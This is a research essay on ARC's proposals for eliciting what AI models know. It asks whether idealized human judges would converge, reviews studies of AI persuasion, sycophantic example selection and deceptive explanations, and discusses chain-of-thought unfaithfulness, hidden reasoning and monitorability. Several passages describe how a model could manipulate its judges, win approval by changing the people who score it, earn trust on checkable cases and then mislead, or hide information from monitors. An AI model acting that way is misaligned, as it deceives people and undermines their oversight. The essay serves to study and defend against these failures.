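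People can fail the condition and still agree about most of what matters to them. Someone who thinks every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly one in ten. But after 30 jams in 300 nights, she puts the chance of a jam tomorrow at 31 in 302, or 10.3 percent, very close to Ann's estimate.

New concepts are a further problem because the theorem compares probabilities for the same set of events. A believer in miasma has no probability, not even zero, for "the virus has mutated", so there is nothing to compare with a virologist's probability. Adding "something I haven't thought of" to the list of possibilities doesn't help much, because it doesn't indicate how likely any particular evidence would be, which Bayes' rule requires. The two people could still come to agree about events they can both describe, such as who will fall ill next week, which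 is another reason to ask narrow questions.

Delegates in ARC's plan would also see different evidence, since each lives through different days. Even if they agreed, they could be wrong. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, on its usual Bayesian reading, is only about what a Bayesian believes. If the lock jams only when it rains, Ann and Ben may agree perfectly and both miss the reason.

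### Whether they would agree about concepts

Two people can know all the same facts about a café and still disagree about whether it is *gezellig*. The usual way to settle such matters is to adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other, and philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of people who do this one case at a time.

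In the model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a concept is a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Suppose the features of a café are warmth, friendly company, soft light and old furniture. Two learners start with the same typical *gezellig* café, which has the first three features but modern furniture, and allow one difference. They then visit a cold café with friendly company, soft light and old furniture. It feels *gezellig* to both, but it differs from their typical case in two ways.

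One learner decides that the typical café is cold, and the other decides that it has old furniture. Each change is as small as possible and makes the new café fit. But when they come to a cold, modern café with soft light and no company, the first learner will call it *gezellig* and the second won't.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with ten learners who never talked to each other. A learner whose feeling about a case conflicted with the concept could change the typical case, change the limit, drop the feeling, or come back to the case later. When the learners started with different concepts, they ended with close to ten different ones. When they all started with the same concept, they agreed more but often still diverged. The more cases they had feelings about, the more conflicts they met and the further apart they ended.

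The number of end points stayed low only when the learners shared nearly everything, including the order of the cases, the way they resolved conflicts, and a ranking of which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this unrealistic, and suspect that real people reach agreement largely by talking to each other. Judges, for instance, have to follow earlier rulings, which stops each from developing a private version of the law. Communication would probably help a series of delegates too, although what they agreed on might depend on who spoke first.

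Real learners also sometimes reverse their judgments about cases, which learners in the model never do. For example, the students who saw fewer and fewer blue dots changed what they called blue without noticing.

### Whether they would agree about values

Professional philosophers are useful for testing whether careful thought keeps people's values from depending on the order in which they meet problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate actions on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it kills one person. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a person in front of it.

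When the switch case came first, 24 percent of participants gave the two actions the same rating, compared with 45 percent when the push case came first. People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly, while people who had accepted the switch still condemned the push.

The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. This was also true of philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had already held a stable opinion about them. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

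The evidence about general principles is weaker. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. According to Schwitzgebel's summary, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62 percent of the philosophers who saw the switch case first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the push case first. When the researchers arranged a second pair of cases to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent.

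The 2015 study did not replicate this effect. Philosophers accepted the doctrine 59 percent of the time in one order and 62 percent in the other. But the study used a different mix of cases, and only 66 of its philosophers were in the condition closest to the original, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. The safest conclusion is that order affects judgments about cases, and that nobody knows how much it affects people's principles.

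The wording of a question mattered even more than the order. Participants read about a disaster that would kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800. Among the philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the text described the results as lives saved, and 79 percent chose it when the text described the same results as deaths. A reporter could truthfully give a delegate either description of a plan, so honest answers alone don't guarantee that two delegates will choose alike.

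These experiments lasted minutes, whereas an idealized learner would have years. Given enough time, people might notice that order had affected them and correct for it. But they would still have to choose which of their conflicting judgments to give up, and more time wouldn't obviously settle that choice.

### Starting from the same commitments

A second computer model gives some idea of how much such choices matter when nobody runs out of time or makes a slip. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a person's views as a set of commitments and a theory, both made of sentences linked by logical arguments. The person's overall score is

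   Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is higher when the person has kept more of her original commitments. The weights on these three measures, a, s and f, add up to one. The person picks the best theory for her commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always ends, because there are finitely many positions and the score never falls.

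Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to prevent a riot, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop it. She considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It supports her first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, she accepts the principle and gives up her belief about diverting the trolley. Someone who cared more about keeping her original beliefs could have kept all three and not accepted the principle.

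In 2023, the philosopher Andreas Freivogel tested whether this process converges. He ran 26,000 simulations on randomly generated arguments about seven sentences and looked at those that reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies exactly what the person believes. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 10,440 led to only one. From the other starting points, about 23 percent, a person who followed the rules perfectly could reach different equilibria. This happened only because the program chose at random when two revisions scored equally well.

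Different starting points led to the same end less often. Of 2,444 pairs of people who each had only one possible end point, 648 (27 percent) ended in the same place. But reflection brought people closer. Seven percent of the pairs began with logically compatible beliefs, and 31 percent ended with them.

Freivogel also tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 starting points led to only 22 final positions, so reflection ruled out most combinations of beliefs. But in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some final position and rejected in another, so reflection didn't settle any single question for everybody.

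Seven abstract sentences are much simpler than anyone's moral outlook, and the random starting points probably differ more than two copies of one person would. The simulated people also couldn't talk to each other or learn anything new. The models are more useful for showing how divergence can happen than for estimating how common it would be.

### Whether there is an ideal judgment to reach

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the difficulty goes deeper than people taking different routes. He was examining a view close to Railton's, on which an ideal version of a person determines what is valuable for her. Carlsmith found the view attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, someone might care about a puppy only because he doesn't know it is a robot with no feelings.

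He imagines giving himself full information, which would take a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny machines that reflect light in intricate patterns. Galaxy Joe says their value is a little like happiness, but that the present Joe can't understand it. The present Joe could make a world of happy puppies instead. By the theory, he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he would also agree with the results of a process that had brainwashed him. He needs some way to tell which processes to trust.

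Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process. The first is to pick one that is best for everybody, such as learning all the facts. But the order in which a person learns them might affect the result, and facts alone may not tell her how to weigh two things she cares about. The second is to use whatever process the person now prefers. But she may have no settled preference, and this method would mean that her opinion about processes could not be wrong, while all her other opinions could still be corrected.

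The third way is to use the process that her ideal self would choose, which is circular. It is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. Many bad processes would also lead people to approve of them. For example, if a novel regularly turned its readers into egoists, those readers would think the novel had helped them see the truth.

Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose what to value, without a further standard to show that the choice is right. This is a serious problem for the constitutive reading of the endorsement standard, at least for questions of value, because the learner's verdict would depend on choices that nothing had settled. The problem doesn't arise when the question is where the diamond is, since its location doesn't depend on how anyone reflects.

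A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. This is very close to ARC's plan, and it helps with obvious improvements, such as thinking about a hard question when one isn't tired, hungry or in danger. But the commenter added that these improvements soon run out, and that even simple ones can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

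Earlier philosophers had doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible. David Sobel (1994) pointed out that to compare the lives a person might lead, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. Some lives depend on not knowing the others. A person who has lived in a modern city can't find out what it is like to have grown up in a traditional religious community and known nothing else. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still have to compare them all at the end.

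Connie Rosati (1995) argued that people need particular traits to appreciate particular lives, and that someone with the traits to appreciate all of them might be so different from the original person that her advice would have no special authority. ARC's delegates avoid the difficulty of one person having to live every life. Rosati's objection still applies, though, because a long enough series of delegates may also end with somebody the first person wouldn't recognize.

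### What to do when the learners disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He called this coherent extrapolated volition and named three ways it might fail to give clear guidance. Spread is uncertainty about what a person would want, such as whether she will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when she would complain whether or not she got the banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Galaxy Joe's machines are a case of extreme distance, and the learners who disagree about the café are a case of spread.

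One response to spread is to count only the judgments that all the paths share. If all the possible learners agree that the diamond is gone, the owner can rely on it. Carlsmith thinks this works for some values too, since hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But complete agreement becomes rare as the number of paths grows. If 100 learners each had an independent 1 percent chance of a slip on an easy question, they would be unanimous only about 37 percent of the time. Requiring, say, 95 percent agreement would fix this, but somebody would have to choose the threshold and decide which paths to include.

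Another response is to give each path a weight and follow the weighted majority. ARC's plan needs something like this, because each person chooses among probability distributions over delegates. Weights always produce an answer, but the answers may contradict one another. Suppose one of three equally weighted learners thinks a café is both friendly and warm, another thinks it is friendly but not warm, and the third thinks it is warm but not friendly. Two of them call it friendly, two call it warm, and two deny that it is both. The weights also need a justification. Weighting every order of learning equally would give most of the weight to orders no sensible person would follow, even though it seems neutral.

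People with different values could also bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that society is unlikely to converge by default on the right moral views and act on them. They put more hope in trade between groups that want different things, although they worry that threats could spoil the gains from trade. Delegates who disagreed about how to use distant resources could similarly divide them. But an owner can't learn from trade which answer is correct, and trade helps little with a single yes-or-no question.

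The remaining option is for the reporter to say that the answer depends on how one learns, and to explain what it depends on. For the café, it could say that people who come to see company as essential would answer no. This tells the owner more than a majority verdict would, and leaves the choice with her. If learners disagree about whether the diamond is on the pedestal, at least one of them is wrong, and the owner should look for the mistake. But if they disagree about whether an alien creature's life matters, they may all have reasoned well, and the owner may prefer a plan that leaves the creature alive while people think about it for longer.

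## An advertisement that changes your conclusions: manipulating the learning process

Learners who reason well can still disagree because they saw different cases in a different order. Someone who wanted them to reach a particular answer could choose the cases and the order. In an example from an appendix to ARC's 2021 report, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer picked because it will eventually make her love paperclips. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Looking back, she can't find any step where her thinking went wrong.

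An honest reporter could tell her beforehand that she would be safe and well fed, but it wouldn't necessarily warn her about the advertisement. The advertisement changes her values in a way that people don't understand, and narrow elicitation lets a reporter treat such effects as chance. A more ambitious reporter might tell people when something they would object to had influenced a decision, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could produce such a reporter.

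The endorsement standard does worse because it makes her conclusion the correct answer. If a good world is one she would endorse after five years of thought, then a world full of paperclips is good, and an AI that showed her the advertisement did nothing wrong.

### When the model teaches its own judge

The idealized learner has to learn the model's concepts, and the model is the obvious teacher. It could choose the order of the lessons, the examples, and how its concepts translate into hers. The translation may be the hardest part to check. In the vault, the model could teach her that "the diamond is on the pedestal" refers to the part of its computation that represents the camera picture. She would look there, find a diamond, and endorse the answer "yes".

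Examples can mislead a learner even if they are all genuine. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people told a chatbot their current guess and then saw another set.

When the sets came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 percent of the people who gave a final answer found the rule. Only 8.4 percent found it when the researchers told the chatbot to choose sets that fitted both the rule and the person's guess. Someone who guessed "each number is two more than the last" might see 8-10-12, a true example that can't show the guess is wrong. People did about as badly with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which sets to choose, and 5.9 percent of them found the rule.

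Careful reasoning doesn't protect the learner from manipulation. Suppose ten possible sets fit a narrow rule, 100 sets including those ten fit a broad rule, and she thinks the two rules are equally likely. If she assumes that the examples come at random from the true rule, each set that fits the narrow rule is ten times as likely to appear if that rule is true as if the broad one is. Three such examples raise her odds for the narrow rule from even to 1,000 to 1. But if the chatbot chose each example because it fitted her guess, the examples give her no evidence for either rule.

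Batista and Griffiths prove that a Bayesian learner who makes this mistake is, on average, no more likely to pick the true rule than before, but she becomes more confident in her guess. The chatbot's only task was to run the game. A model rewarded in training for winning the learner's endorsement could choose such examples much more systematically.

### Averaging over the people you might have become

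ARC's defense doesn't require anybody to detect the manipulation. Before the viewer saw the advertisement, she could have gone on to see any of many others, each leading to a possible future self. She doesn't know how advertisements affect her values, so she has no reason to trust one of these selves more than another. Christiano and colleagues would therefore consult all of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements and only one makes people love paperclips. The future self who saw that one gives a world full of paperclips 100 points out of 100, and the other 999 future selves each give it 2, so its average is 2.1. An ordinary prosperous world gets 10 points from the paperclip lover and 80 from everyone else, for an average of 79.9. The AI should therefore aim for the ordinary world. Nobody has to know how the advertisement works, or even that there was one, to reach this result.

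This works because manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. An advertisement chosen at random would manipulate people 1 time in 1,000, but a marketer who can predict the effects of each advertisement will choose a manipulative one every time.

The AI therefore has to work out what the viewer would have thought if the marketer had chosen differently. This is fairly easy when the AI compares its own possible actions, because it predicts the results of each anyway. It is much harder when a rival makes the choice. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as capable as the marketer could do it. A weaker AI might know only that somebody was trying to sell paperclips, and would have to discount the viewer's new opinion for that reason. Christiano and colleagues think these "what if" questions may remain an open problem even after somebody has built an honest reporter.

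Someone also has to decide which advertisements count as possible. If paperclip makers had already bought most of the airtime, 600 of the 1,000 advertisements she might see could have the effect. The average would then be 60.8 for the paperclip world and 38 for the ordinary world.

### When staying sane is the rare result

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own defense. Suppose that people breathing slightly different air would feel fine but lose their judgment, so gradually that someone watching from outside wouldn't notice. Suppose also that ordinary air is the only one of 1,000 possible mixtures in which people stay sane. Someone who didn't know this would have no reason to prefer one mixture to another, so the average would give her sane self a weight of only 1 in 1,000, discounting her judgment just as it discounts the paperclip lover's.

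Learning a model's concepts has the same problem. If only one course of study in 1,000 teaches them, the average will mostly reflect the opinions of people who never understood the model, and will give little weight to the learner whose judgment the endorsement standard relies on. ARC's average covers only futures that look equally good beforehand, so the person can leave out courses she knows are useless. But she could give the good course extra weight only if she recognized it before taking it.

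Christiano and colleagues reply that the average should be a presumption that a good argument can overturn. One such argument is that some conditions, such as breathing ordinary air, are closest to those in which people have always lived. They don't want to favor whatever would have happened without the AI's involvement, because other manipulators may have influenced it. They also suggest shielding people from some changes, or agreeing with other AIs to change things slowly.

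They consider the problem of the air easier than the problem of the marketer, because in the first case nobody is trying to get around the precautions. That seems right. But the argument from familiar conditions doesn't help the idealized learner much, since no human has ever been in her situation.

### Judges who live in another world

An AI that seeks high scores for its plans might find it easier to change the people who give the scores than to do good work. Suppose one plan earns money in a competitive market, leaving people with more choices, and they give the result 70 points. Another plan skips that work and makes people easy to please, and they give the result 95. If the people living with each result are the ones who score it, the AI will choose the second plan.

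ARC's second safeguard is to have people in one possible future judge a different future. They would question the AI about what happened to the easily pleased people there, and might give that world 10 points. The AI would then gain nothing by changing that world's inhabitants.

Christiano and colleagues think this can probably work, but they note that the judges may want different things from anyone in the world they are judging. The judges might then condemn a change that its inhabitants were right to welcome. A marketer may already have influenced the judges too.

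The separation doesn't protect the learning process either. A judge who needs the model's concepts to understand the other world still has to learn them, and if the model teaches her, it can influence her verdict without affecting the world she is judging.

### How far AI can shift people's judgment

Nobody has shown that a ten-second advertisement can change someone's values for life, but experiments have measured smaller changes over much shorter periods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

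The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. When they contacted people again a month after one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested, ahead of storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Another language model checked 466,769 of the factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate overall, but in the most persuasive combinations 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent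 on average.

The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Listeners could barely tell when they were being told falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

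In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but a learner would have lessons for years, and each one could renew the effect.

An explanation can make a false answer more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). People could then change their ratings after seeing feedback from GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason. Labeling a false headline "true" raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a made-up reason raised it by a further 0.32.

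Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because honest feedback often confirmed what people already thought. Explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they didn't logically support their conclusions, so some people probably noticed the flaw. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

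A learner might hope to find out over time whether her teacher is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about physics, logic and probability. Each person had five conversations with a language model, which argued for an assigned answer. The model was right in the first four conversations for some people and wrong in all four for others.

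When people were unsure of the answers and nobody told them the correct ones, the model's record of accuracy made almost no difference to how often it persuaded them. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90 percent of the people it had always given the right answer and 89 percent of those it had always given the wrong one.

In a later experiment, the fifth question was one that each person had already answered correctly with great confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among people who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the model persuaded 21 percent of those it had misled before and 67 percent of those it had always helped. Feedback protected people from a teacher that was always wrong, but it left them more exposed to one that was honest until the fifth question. A model in the vault could likewise earn people's trust on the runs they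 can check and mislead them about the rest.

### What other safeguards would cost

Several independent teachers would make it harder for any one of them to steer the learner. If each of three teachers independently has a 10 percent chance of misleading her about a question, the chance that at least two of them do is only 2.8 percent. If the teachers are copies of one model, that chance could be 10 percent. Independence is expensive because it requires training separate models that all acquire the concept.

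She could also learn without the AI's help, by studying the model directly and choosing her own examples. This takes much longer, and ARC worried that people may never learn everything a model knows through this kind of science. People are also not very good at choosing examples. In the original number game, from 1960, most people tested sets that fit their own guess, so they rarely discovered that the guess was too narrow.

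Asking her earlier self to approve each step is less demanding, but it does little to stop a teacher who changes her opinion gradually. Suppose she refuses any lesson that would shift her opinion by more than two points out of 100. A teacher who shifts it by one point per lesson can still move her 60 points in 60 lessons. She could also refuse any total change of more than 20 points, but then she would refuse a good education too. For example, someone who believes that miasma causes cholera ought to change her mind completely when she learns that it spreads through water.

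Limiting the questions people ask is probably the most reliable safeguard. If they ask only whether the diamond is on the pedestal, somebody can eventually open the vault and find that a manipulated learner answered wrongly. But then people can't use the method for questions about what is good, which is where the paperclip advertisement is harmful.

Developers could also limit the teacher. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, and it then persuaded people no better than debaters who had practiced against it. But people's ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100, so a limit that weakens persuasion may weaken teaching by a similar amount.

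Warning people takes less effort. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which some people saw a general warning before a conversation with a model that tried to change their views. As its title indicates, the warning helped. But when *Just the Facts* (2026) told believers in conspiracy theories that an AI would try to change their minds, the conversation reduced their belief about as much as it did without the warning. That AI argued against false beliefs with real evidence, so people who changed their minds despite the warning may have been reasoning well.

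### Telling teaching from manipulation

A learner could refuse manipulative lessons if she could recognize them. Looking for false statements isn't enough, because the number sets that misled people in the guessing game were genuine examples.

She could also look for manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often models use manipulative cues separately from how much they change people's beliefs and behavior. The separation is useful because a model can try to manipulate people and fail. But in *Just the Facts*, an AI that gave people facts without openly trying to persuade them reduced belief in conspiracy theories as much as one that argued with them. A marketer who persuades people by choosing which facts they hear might never use a cue that such a test would detect.

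A better test is whether the lessons would have led people to a different conclusion if the facts had been different. Developers could put diamonds in 50 of 100 vaults and have the model teach a different person about each vault. If 49 of the people taught about full vaults conclude that the diamond is there, and so do 48 of those taught about empty ones, the lessons carry almost no information about the diamond. This test doesn't require the endorsement standard, because people can open the vaults and check. But a model might teach honestly only where people can check.

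We can't check whether a world full of paperclips is good by looking, as we could check what is in a vault by opening it. We could tell the viewer how the marketer chose the advertisement and see whether she changes her mind. Many people would, but a good enough advertisement might also make her grateful to the marketer, and we would have to decide whether to trust her gratitude. We could instead say that someone has "fully learned" only if nobody manipulated her, but this is circular if manipulation means whatever leads her to the wrong verdict.

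ARC's emphasis on selection suggests a way to avoid this circle, which is to say that a lesson manipulates someone if the teacher chose it for the conclusion it would lead to. But that definition also covers a parent who picks bedtime stories to make a child value honesty. To object to the marketer and not the parent, we have to say that honesty is worth valuing and paperclips are not.

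## Explanations of AI reasoning that people accept but that are false

A learner can come to believe false things about a model even when nobody is trying to persuade her. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but the model had used a different one.

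In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation with an approximate copy of the model, built from 30 million features that often match human concepts. In the copy, two routes ran in parallel.

1. One route estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92.
2. The other route worked out only the last digit. It looked up, as if in a memorized table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
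3. The model combined the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

Neither route carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude explained itself, and found the same features active.

A copy can differ from the original, so the researchers tested the copy's features in Claude itself. In one test, Claude had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which required calculating the year as 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for "6 + 9" was active there too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 + 9", the year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude itself uses the last-digit route, and in more than one setting.

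Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation was wrong because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without them. Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating it, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock.

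### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its readers. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgment. Claude's explanation of how it adds is plausible but largely unfaithful. A true explanation would probably be less plausible, because few people add the way Claude does.

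Choosing explanations by whether people endorse them favors plausible ones. Suppose raters accept the schoolbook account 95% of the time and the account with two routes 60% of the time. A model trained to win their approval would learn to give the schoolbook account. More ratings wouldn't correct this, because the raters can't see the computation.

Evidence suggests that people prefer explanations for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked about 125 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to eight difficult exam problems in math and science. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Some saw only the answers. Others also saw the reasoning text the model wrote while solving the problem, a summary of that text, or arguments a different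 model wrote afterwards.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

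The last column shows whether people thought the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to arguments from a model that played no part in reaching the answer, and the lowest to the text that the answering model produced.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw nothing. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that reasoning texts make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 judgments in each group. The gap in perceived helpfulness is far larger and is based on about twice as many ratings.

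### What readers take from a reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a learner would naturally study it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

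Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in an AI's reasoning text influence later ones. They used reasoning texts by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 grade-school math problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the original.

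Eighty people, all with university degrees, read a later sentence and four earlier ones, and tried to pick the one earlier sentence that had influenced it. They averaged 29 percent correct over 50 questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and none scored above 48 percent. Spending longer on a question didn't help. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40 percent of the time.

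People may fail this test even when they understand the reasoning. In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and readers had to pick the earlier sentence that influenced the model's statement "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the model's remark that it would break the problem down step by step. Another earlier sentence repeated the length of each sprint, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the length was still in the problem. A reader who chose the sentence repeating the length understood the arithmetic but not which sentence the model depended on. People scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 percent, below chance, on Qwen3's.

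In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would answer about police officers. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but explanations that raise confidence so much more than accuracy would be a poor way to teach people how a model behaves.

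### What reasoning texts leave out

Researchers doubted models' written reasoning before most people used it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models similar questions that differed in a feature meant to bias the answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

In later tests, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Anthropic ran such a test on reasoning models in 2025, and the models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the unfaithful reasoning in Anthropic's test tended to be longer than the faithful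 reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also reports a 2026 study by Young of 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The paper also cites work in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

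Hint tests have become harder to use on newer models. Anthropic has written that Claude Opus 4 uses planted hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If a model ignores a hint, researchers can't check whether its explanation discloses using it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's statement but, as its title indicates, argues that the tests are still useful.

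Hint tests also catch only one of the three kinds of unfaithfulness that Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In the first, which hint tests can catch, a model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. In the second, the model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers look for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops as expected. In the third, the model hides information in its choice of words, so rewording the text should make its answers worse.

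Their audit, which covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026, found no leading developer that reports a full set of such tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and that it is better at deliberately controlling what it writes. Google DeepMind also called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but found its reasoning still readable and informative. Anthropic's audits of its models keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so we can't rank the models by these statements.

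### When an incomplete text is still useful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can leave things out and still be useful to people who monitor a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, rather than as a full account of its reasoning. On this view, the scratchpad is useful if it contains enough for a monitor to notice what the model is doing.

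The *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarizes experiments in which METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue. But a model can follow a one-line hint without writing anything down.

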